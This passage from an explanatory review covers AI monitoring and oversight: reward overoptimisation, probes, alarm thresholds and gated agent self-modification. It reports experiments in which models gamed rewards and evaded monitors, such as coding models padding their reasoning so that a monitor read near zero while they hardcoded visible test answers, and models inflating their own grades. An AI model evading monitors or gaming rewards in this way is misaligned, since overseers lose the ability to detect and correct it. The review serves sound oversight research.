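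*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and fits the reinforcement learning formula to them. Overoptimization therefore still occurs when there is no explicit score.

The amount of data behind the proxy also limits how much optimisation it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

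$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. The comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many random draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation can't bring any more improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Data is an expensive remedy, since 500 times as many comparisons would raise a gain proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

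A proxy's accuracy on a test beforehand may not show how well it will hold up when a system is trained against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before choosing between two stories and one that answered immediately. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But writing models trained with the judges that answered immediately had the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one pair of runs, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the model trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961.

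The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold ratings came from another language model, and a limited follow-up with a different model was inconclusive. Still, the result is a warning against choosing a monitor for its AUROC on a fixed set of cases.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation starts to do harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. The successful prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$ shows that the first claim does not hold in every case. But that prediction relied on gold scores from weaker optimisation of the same kind of system. For a safety monitor, the equivalent would be reliable measurements of true danger, and developers want the monitor partly because they lack those measurements.

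### The limits of KL divergence

Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation of one number by limiting or penalising a second, the KL divergence from the starting model. Like the Goal Drift Index, KL divergence measures how much a system's outputs have changed, but not whether the change is good or bad.

Averaging can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a serious crime, and training raises the model's chance of helping from one in a million to almost 100%. The divergence on that prompt is about 13.8, but averaged over all prompts it is 0.0014. Picking the better of two answers to every prompt may do no harm, yet it produces a divergence of 0.19, over a hundred times that average.

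The same KL divergence can also mean different things for different training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a limit chosen for one method would be wrong for the other. They also found that penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

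With heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on KL divergence may not limit exploitation. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 1,000, raising that chance to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of 0.08. If it also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reward of a million, raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds about the same amount but produces a divergence of only 0.00015.

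A different measure of distance can detect this. The $\chi^2$ divergence adds up $(P(x)-Q(x))^2/Q(x)$, so it penalises large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more heavily. In both cases it is about 100. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners that exploit learned rewards, cites a proof that limiting $\chi^2$ divergence gives guarantees that limiting KL divergence can't. The $\chi^2$ divergence still measures only change, so developers who limit it also need a way to tell whether the change is harmful.

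People who watch only the reward and the KL divergence during training may miss a loss of quality, because the reward rises as it should and the divergence stays within its limit. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the loss remains invisible until somebody runs an evaluation that plays no part in training.

### The same near-zero reading with and without cheating

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested what happens when developers put a monitor for misbehaviour into the training objective. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to solve short Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test, and the reward depended on passing it. The model could cheat by writing a program that returned the answer the visible test expected. They counted an output as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

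Two monitors are based on the idea that a cheating model's answer is set almost from the start, whereas a real solution takes shape as the model reasons. The first monitor cuts the model off at five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning, and makes it answer immediately. It does this four times at each point and checks how often the forced answer matches the final one. If three of the four answers match at the 25% point, the score there is 0.75. The overall score is a weighted average over the five points. The second monitor uses only the 25% point, which takes about a fifth of the computation. A third monitor is a linear probe on the model's activations.

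All three monitors passed a test on 256 saved outputs from a run without a monitor, half of which involved cheating. The probe had an AUROC of 0.775, the five-point score 0.751 and the single-point score 0.732. A language model that read the outputs scored 0.505, about the same as chance, and the researchers dropped it. They then trained three models against each remaining monitor, changing only the random seed.

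| Monitor in training | Run | Median score on that monitor at the end | Outputs that cheated | Outputs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point score | 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five-point score | 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five-point score | 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Single-point score | 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Single-point score | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Single-point score | 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |
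| Probe | 1 | near 0 | 95.3% | 0.8% |
| Probe | 2 | near 0 | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| Probe | 3 | near 0 | 96.1% | 0.8% |

In the six runs with the first two monitors, the median score was zero whether the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its outputs or in 88% to 94%, so a developer who saw only the median couldn't have told these runs apart. The average score was no better. Among the runs with the single-point monitor, the one that cheated most had the lowest average (0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two).

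The models that cheated had learned to delay their answers. In one run, all 128 final outputs opened with a similar sentence about carefully reading the test cases, and almost all of the cheating outputs then hardcoded the visible answer. The opening filler pushed the answer past the points where the monitor cut the reasoning off. The monitor still measured early commitment correctly, but early commitment was no longer related to cheating.

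The training setup made this trick easy. The rules required at least 40 words of reasoning, which gave the model a place to put the filler. The penalty also applied only to outputs that committed earlier than the average of a group of eight, so a group in which every output delayed its answer received no penalty. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a near-zero score easy to reach. But these rules don't explain their main result, because the runs with little cheating had the same rules and the same median score.

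The probe failed because the training software read it in the wrong place. The researchers had validated it on activations from the end of the model's code. During training, the software first added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, along with the reply "Yes", and took the reading at the end of that reply. The reading there was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so it gave training almost no information. These runs didn't test whether a model can learn to fool a working probe, but they do show that an AUROC applies only to the place where it was measured. Running a few known cheats through the training software would probably have exposed the mistake.

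With three runs per monitor and one model with 8 billion parameters, the experiment can't show how often training against such monitors fails or whether the monitors helped. Three of the six runs with a commitment score ended with little cheating. None of the probe runs did, and the single run without a monitor had a cheating rate of 98.4%. But one of the other runs began to cheat heavily only at step 96 of 120, so longer training might have changed the runs that had little cheating. The penalty for moving away from the original model was also very weak, and earlier work had often found cheating and evasion in that setting. Still, one example of each outcome is enough to show that a near-zero score is compatible with both heavy cheating and little cheating.

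Working probes aren't immune to optimisation pressure, because models can learn to evade activation monitors while continuing the behaviour that the monitors should detect.

### Probes refitted during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) presents evidence against a blanket rule that developers should never train against tools that read a model's internals. Some people draw this rule from results like these because they expect training to stop the tools from working and leave the behaviour in place. The paper's main idea is to keep updating the probe as the model changes.

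At each training step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a probe scores the activations for every word. Training then updates the model to lower these scores, while a KL penalty keeps its answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's. The researchers then run a fixed set of labelled examples through the updated model and refit the probe to the new activations. For comparison, they also train models against a frozen probe.

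Researchers tried to make two models less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed, and Mistral 7B, which had no moderation mechanism. With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a standard score. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level.

The frozen probes failed because training shifted all the activations together. Suppose a probe flags readings above 0, and harmful answers have a reading of 2 and harmless ones $-1$. If training lowers every reading by 3, these become $-1$ and $-4$. The probe then flags nothing, although it still ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one. Refitting moves the threshold to between $-4$ and $-1$, so the model can't avoid detection by shifting everything again. The refitted probes also changed direction during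 training, by up to about 90 degrees.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a group of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones, with little or no loss of general ability. The test had only 100 prompts, so chance could easily move a score by 0.05. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints by their scores on the same prompts, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller. This is a mild form of the selection problem in the worked case above.

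New linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models could also still detect the property. For harmfulness, their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For honesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99.

But a working probe doesn't show that training improved the model's behaviour. Models trained against frozen probes were still harmful, and new probes worked about equally well on them. The trained model also hadn't written the labelled examples. A high AUROC on them shows that the model still represents harmful or dishonest text differently from other text, but the probe might miss a harmful plan of the model's own.

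The trained models scored lower on harmfulness, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and a large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A probe penalises harmful activations without defining a good answer, so a model can avoid the penalty by producing nonsense. The honesty results were better in this respect, because the answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false claim in the question.

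The conditions were much more favourable than in the coding experiment:

| Condition | Coding experiment | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the bad behaviour | Yes, cheating passed the visible test | None |
| Monitor during training | Fixed | Refitted after each step |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Very weak | Substantial, on ordinary instructions |
| Training steps | 120 | 50 for harmlessness, 30 for honesty |
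| Where the monitor took its reading | At points in the reasoning, or after an added question | At every word the model wrote |

The most important difference is probably that training with refitted probes didn't reward harm or dishonesty, so the model lost little by giving them up. In the coding experiment, a model that stopped cheating could lose reward, so it benefited from finding a way to cheat while keeping its score low. The comparison with frozen probes shows that refitting made a difference when misbehaviour wasn't rewarded, but not whether it would be enough when it was. Researchers could test this by refitting probes in the coding experiment. The refitted-probe study also leaves open whether its results would hold under stronger optimisation.

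Refitting also needs correctly labelled examples. These are practical to get for harmful requests, because large collections already exist. They would be harder to get for a new kind of misbehaviour that an agent discovers while modifying itself.

### Models that grade themselves

A system that reports its own number can lower it directly, without filler or shifted activations. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies a model that answers a question and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of earning it. If the grade is the reward, a grade of 1 earns the maximum however bad the answer is. A model that accurately reports an expected score of 0.7 receives 0.3 less than that maximum every time.

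The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: simple arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising news articles. In one condition, the grade the model gave itself was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external score. In the third, it didn't grade itself.

On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05. The model with an external reward and no self-grading scored about 0.20. Inflation, the difference between the grade and the external score, was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so inflating the grade didn't always replace learning the task.

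Separating the grade from the reward reduced inflation on summaries from 0.92 to about 0.55, and inflation on the other two tasks was near zero or negative. Africa and Ting interpret the remaining 0.55 as overconfidence. Some of it may instead reflect a difference in scale, because the external score measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few. The experiments covered only two fairly small models and 500 rounds of training, and the way to cheat was unusually simple.

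Keeping a model's grades of itself out of its reward protects them only if nothing else depends on them. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Grades may also become inflated without the model understanding how they are used. If a gate accepts whichever versions grade themselves as safest, it will favour versions that grade themselves generously, including those that do so by accident.

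## How often would an alarm be wrong, and what should it be allowed to decide?

Even if nobody has trained a system to lower the monitor's reading, most alarms may be false because danger is rare. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous episodes and 1% of safe ones. In a million episodes, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.94%, are real.

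If a share $\pi$ of episodes is dangerous, and the monitor flags a share $D$ of the dangerous ones and $A$ of the safe ones, then the precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)A}.$$

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so it doesn't reveal this problem. If the readings from safe and dangerous episodes followed normal distributions with the same spread, the monitor in this example would have an AUROC of about 0.997. For half of its alarms to be correct, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.0095% while still detecting the same share of dangerous episodes.

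Test sets usually contain a much larger share of dangerous cases than ordinary use does. In the main test of the trait-space monitor, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous and 213 of the 218 alarms were real. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adjusts for this difference in evaluating a detector of failed agent runs. At least 97% of the detector's alarms were real in a test where 87% of the runs failed, but that share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

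Precision also depends on what the safe cases look like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that may come under an attacker's control. With attacks in 2% of runs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the safe runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases that looked like attacks. Predicting precision therefore requires knowing what the safe runs will look like as well as how rare attacks are.

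### Many checks in one run

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, with a check at each. If a safe run has $n$ independent checks, each with a false positive rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a monitor makes 100 independent checks during each run, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 63% of safe runs. If one run in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one flagged run in 6,300 would be dangerous, even if the monitor never missed a dangerous run.

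Successive readings in a run usually resemble each other, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run may be lower than if the checks were independent. If all 100 checks always agreed, it would stay at 1%. In the worst case, no two checks ever raise a false alarm in the same run, and the separate chances add up to 100%. People therefore can't work out how often a safe run will set off an alarm from the error rate of a single check, and have to measure it on whole runs.

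Sequential tests like the bets in the Statistical Gödel Machine can limit the chance of any false alarm during a run. *E-valuator* (2025) applies one to the scores that an agent receives at each step. *CURA* (2026) calibrates alarms for agents that operate computers. With a 10% limit, it had false alarms in 5.6% of successful runs but caught only 41% of failures. With a 5% limit, it caught 24% of failures.

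*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a robot-control experiment in which a high AUROC coexisted with frequent warnings. The experiment monitored OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with a clear view, but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. The researchers trained a linear probe on one layer's activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. In the failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe picked out the last 15 steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much the robot's actions varied when the researchers slightly shifted the image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

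The researchers then set a threshold that 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes exceeded. A warning began after two such steps in a row and lasted for three steps. The probe raised 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode, although warnings covered only 2.63% of the steps. At three steps per warning, this implies episodes of nearly 400 steps, long enough for a rare error to happen several times.

Some of those warnings may have been correct, because 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main test failed. But the AUROC is probably too high, because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so that disturbance couldn't test the probe.

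### From a score to an alarm policy

An alarm needs a threshold, a rule for combining readings, and a definition of what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited monitors in four settings to see how strong a claim the evidence for each could support. The weakest claim is that the activations contain relevant information, which a probe can show by ranking unseen cases well. A stronger claim is that the probe improves on predictions made from the text available at the same moment. To count as a valid alarm, a monitor also had to keep false alarms within a fixed limit and detect at least 80% of the target cases, using a threshold chosen before the test.

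The results below are for monitors that combined activations with text. The budget is the highest false positive rate the threshold was supposed to allow.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected with a 5% budget | Detected with a 10% budget | Actual false positives with the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
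| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the four qualified as a valid alarm, but activations helped in the first two settings. With a 5% budget, text alone detected 37.8% of high-stakes requests, while text and activations together detected 64.2%.

The tests of agents with planted instructions show how much a monitor's measured performance depends on whether it is scored per attempt or per case. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao had planned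 to have at least 40 such cases. Scoring by case suits a system that retries tasks, and the results would differ for one that tries only once.

Calibration failed in this setting too. A threshold meant to allow 10% false positives produced 18.7% when the probe used activations alone. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a gap that large would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed in a way that affected the probe.

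For the web agent, Gao had too few safe cases to set any threshold. Suppose developers set the threshold at the highest reading among $m$ independent safe cases. The true false positive rate can exceed 5% only if all $m$ cases came from the lowest 95% of safe readings, and the chance of that is $0.95^m$. This falls below 5% at $m = 59$, but Gao had only 23 cases. Certifying a rate of 1% in the same way takes 299 safe cases, and certifying the 0.0095% rate that would make half the alarms real in the opening example takes more than 31,000. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases.

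Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can be a mistake, because a probe that ranks cases better overall can make a worse alarm. Gao compared two probes that predicted refusals, with AUROCs of 0.918 and 0.934. With a 10% false-positive budget, the probe with the higher AUROC detected fewer refusals (77.8% compared with 81.1%) and raised more false alarms (8.7% compared with 6.7%). A probe's AUROC depends on how well it ranks dangerous cases above all safe cases, including those with readings too low for any sensible threshold to flag. Gao had trained the probe with the lower AUROC to rank well only where false positives were below 10%. The comparison was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results, and the same approach with a 5% budget cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

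### What changed between testing and production at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probes had to work on real traffic. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, because training on long ones cost about 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so they tested the probes on prompts that hid an attack request among whole repositories of code.

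| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each of 20 components | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging the score over all tokens dilutes a short attack until it hardly changes the result. Taking the highest score prevents this, but as with repeated checks, a long prompt then gives hundreds of thousands of chances for an accidental high score. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens removes many isolated spikes while keeping the attack visible, and Kramár and colleagues selected a probe of this kind for further experiments.

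The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to get past safeguards. Its false positive rate of 1.23% on long prompts is also high when attacks are rare. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the probe's flags on long prompts would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested using the probe alone for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

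### When stopping is worth it

Whether 0.94% is a good enough reason to stop a system depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged episode is dangerous, $F$ the cost of stopping a safe episode, and $M$ the cost of letting a dangerous one continue. The expected cost of stopping is $(1-p)F$ and the expected cost of continuing is $pM$, so stopping is better if

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

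If only 0.94% of alarms are correct, stopping at each one saves money only if a miss costs more than about 105 times as much as a false alarm. If stopping a safe episode wastes $1,000 of work, a miss would have to cost more than about $105,000. A miss could plausibly cost that much if the agent controls a company's servers, but not if it sorts holiday photos.

Medicine has long used the same rule. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

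The rule assumes that stopping prevents the harm. If it did so only half the time, the required ratio would double to about 210. Interrupting an agent can also spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) considers an intervention that rescues a failing run with probability $r$ and ruins a successful one with probability $d$. Intervening raises the success rate only if the share of runs that would otherwise fail, $p$, is greater than $d/(r+d)$. With $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, that share must be more than a third. Gao notes that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can lead to interventions that make an agent less successful.

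Developers often express how bad misses and false alarms are by weighting their rates, which can be misleading because the rates don't reflect how vastly safe prompts outnumber attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm, although they may appear to treat a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss.

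### Triggering tests and clearing a system

An alarm can be a good reason to test even if 99% of alarms are false. In the opening example, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to 0.94%, a 94-fold increase. If an alarm triggers a test instead of a shutdown, $F$ includes only the resources the test uses, and developers would find one dangerous episode for about every 106 tests, compared with one for every 10,000 if they picked episodes at random.

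A second monitor can make the evidence much stronger, but only if its errors differ from the first's. If both had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, 47% of the episodes that both flagged would be dangerous. But two monitors may make mistakes on the same cases. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for agents that might leak information. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. With a threshold set for whole episodes, it caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes. When the agent was stopped only if a text monitor also raised an alarm, the two monitors together caught at most 9, with no detectable benefit from the second.

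Anthropic has used internal readings as leads in audits before releasing models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a model to describe another model's activations in words. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers checked their conclusions by other means, such as steering or inspecting the training data. With these checks, a wrong description wastes some time but doesn't settle a conclusion by itself.

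Now suppose developers let a system skip the tests when its reading is low. In the opening example, the monitor gives no alarm in 989,901 safe episodes and 5 dangerous ones, so the probability of danger after a low reading is about one in 198,000. This probability is low mostly because the example assumes that danger was rare to begin with. The low reading reduced the probability only about 20-fold.

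The probability of danger may also be too high to justify skipping a test. If a test always detects danger and thereby prevents a loss a million times greater than the expense of testing, skipping it is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is below one in a million.

The factor of 20 depends almost entirely on the 5% miss rate, which is much harder to establish than a false positive rate. By the same arithmetic as for safe cases, developers would need to test 59 independent dangerous cases, and detect them all, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. For a miss rate of at most 0.1%, they would need 2,995. Safe cases are plentiful, but developers have to find or create dangerous ones that resemble the dangers the system will produce. If the system changes itself, those dangers may still be unknown. If the monitor completely misses a new kind of danger, as the trait-space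 monitor did with the larger Qwen model before recalibration, a low reading is no evidence that the danger is absent.

The two uses also differ in how people discover mistakes. A false alarm leads to a test that can expose it, but nobody tests after a false clearance, so the mistake can stay hidden until it does harm. Optimisation pressure makes this worse, since models trained against a monitor ended with near-zero scores whether they cheated heavily or rarely.

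People can respond to a reading without stopping everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. On its warning scale of 0 to 5, level 1 means that the behaviour has appeared only in research, and level 3 means repeated incidents with a consistent pattern in real use. Under a scheme like this, people could respond to an unconfirmed reading with closer monitoring and reserve stronger measures for confirmed behaviour.

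### A gate that requires corroboration

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses readings to start an investigation and requires further evidence before it keeps a change. The agent can write new rules for its own behaviour, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. The agent cannot reach the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules.

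The process has four steps:

- Detect. After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. A warning follows if the score has gained less than 0.02 on its earlier peak for ten turns while that peak is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below the peak.
- Notice. The harness checks whether something specific also went wrong, such as an incorrect tool call. Only a corroborated warning becomes a stored case that can later support a permanent change. An uncorroborated one is just a note to the agent.
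- Heal. The agent reads the notice and proposes a rule, which applies provisionally.
- Validate. The harness replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, in which the agent had done something well. To become permanent, the rule must improve the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no measured score may fall by 0.05 or more in any replay.

When replay is impossible, the harness uses a weaker test. It checks whether the original problem becomes less common over the next three sessions, but does not check for damage elsewhere.

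Agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the harness made 1,244 of them permanent. It rejected 383 after replay, of which 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only for improvement would have accepted all 211. On the one benchmark where replay was impossible, the harness used a weaker test and accepted all 70 proposals.

The agent with the harness had a higher average task score than an ordinary agent in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test the same agent without the validation step, so the gains may come from letting the agent write rules at all. The scores measured only how well the agents did their tasks, not how safely.

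The evaluator was biased during development. It consisted partly of language models, which marked the agent down for using the harness's own read-only tools. In a sample of their explanations, 14% cited these tools as a fault, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. After the researchers changed the evaluator's instructions, the figures fell to 0.17% and one. Such errors can't make a rule permanent by themselves, because a warning only starts the process, as Tayebati and colleagues argue. But validation by replay uses scores from the same evaluator, so a bias could affect both the warning and the evidence meant to corroborate it. Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach prevents tampering but doesn't make the scores accurate. The main experiments used the corrected instructions, so they didn't test whether the gate could withstand a biased evaluator.

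The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run as the ordinary agent, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for its scores. A company might accept that for overnight software work, but probably not when a customer is waiting in a chat.

Rules that passed individually could also do harm together. In one run, the harness's advantage over the ordinary agent fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to $-0.016$ in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A separate check replayed stored cases with all the rules active, but it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in single cases, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks.

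At most five replays are also weak evidence, because agents' results vary so much by chance. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated experiments with two methods that let web agents learn from written memories. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three identical runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with one of the methods. Compared with no memory, that method raised the average success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which started with easier ones, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled them. A change may therefore pass a few replays because of luck or the order in which the agent met its tasks.
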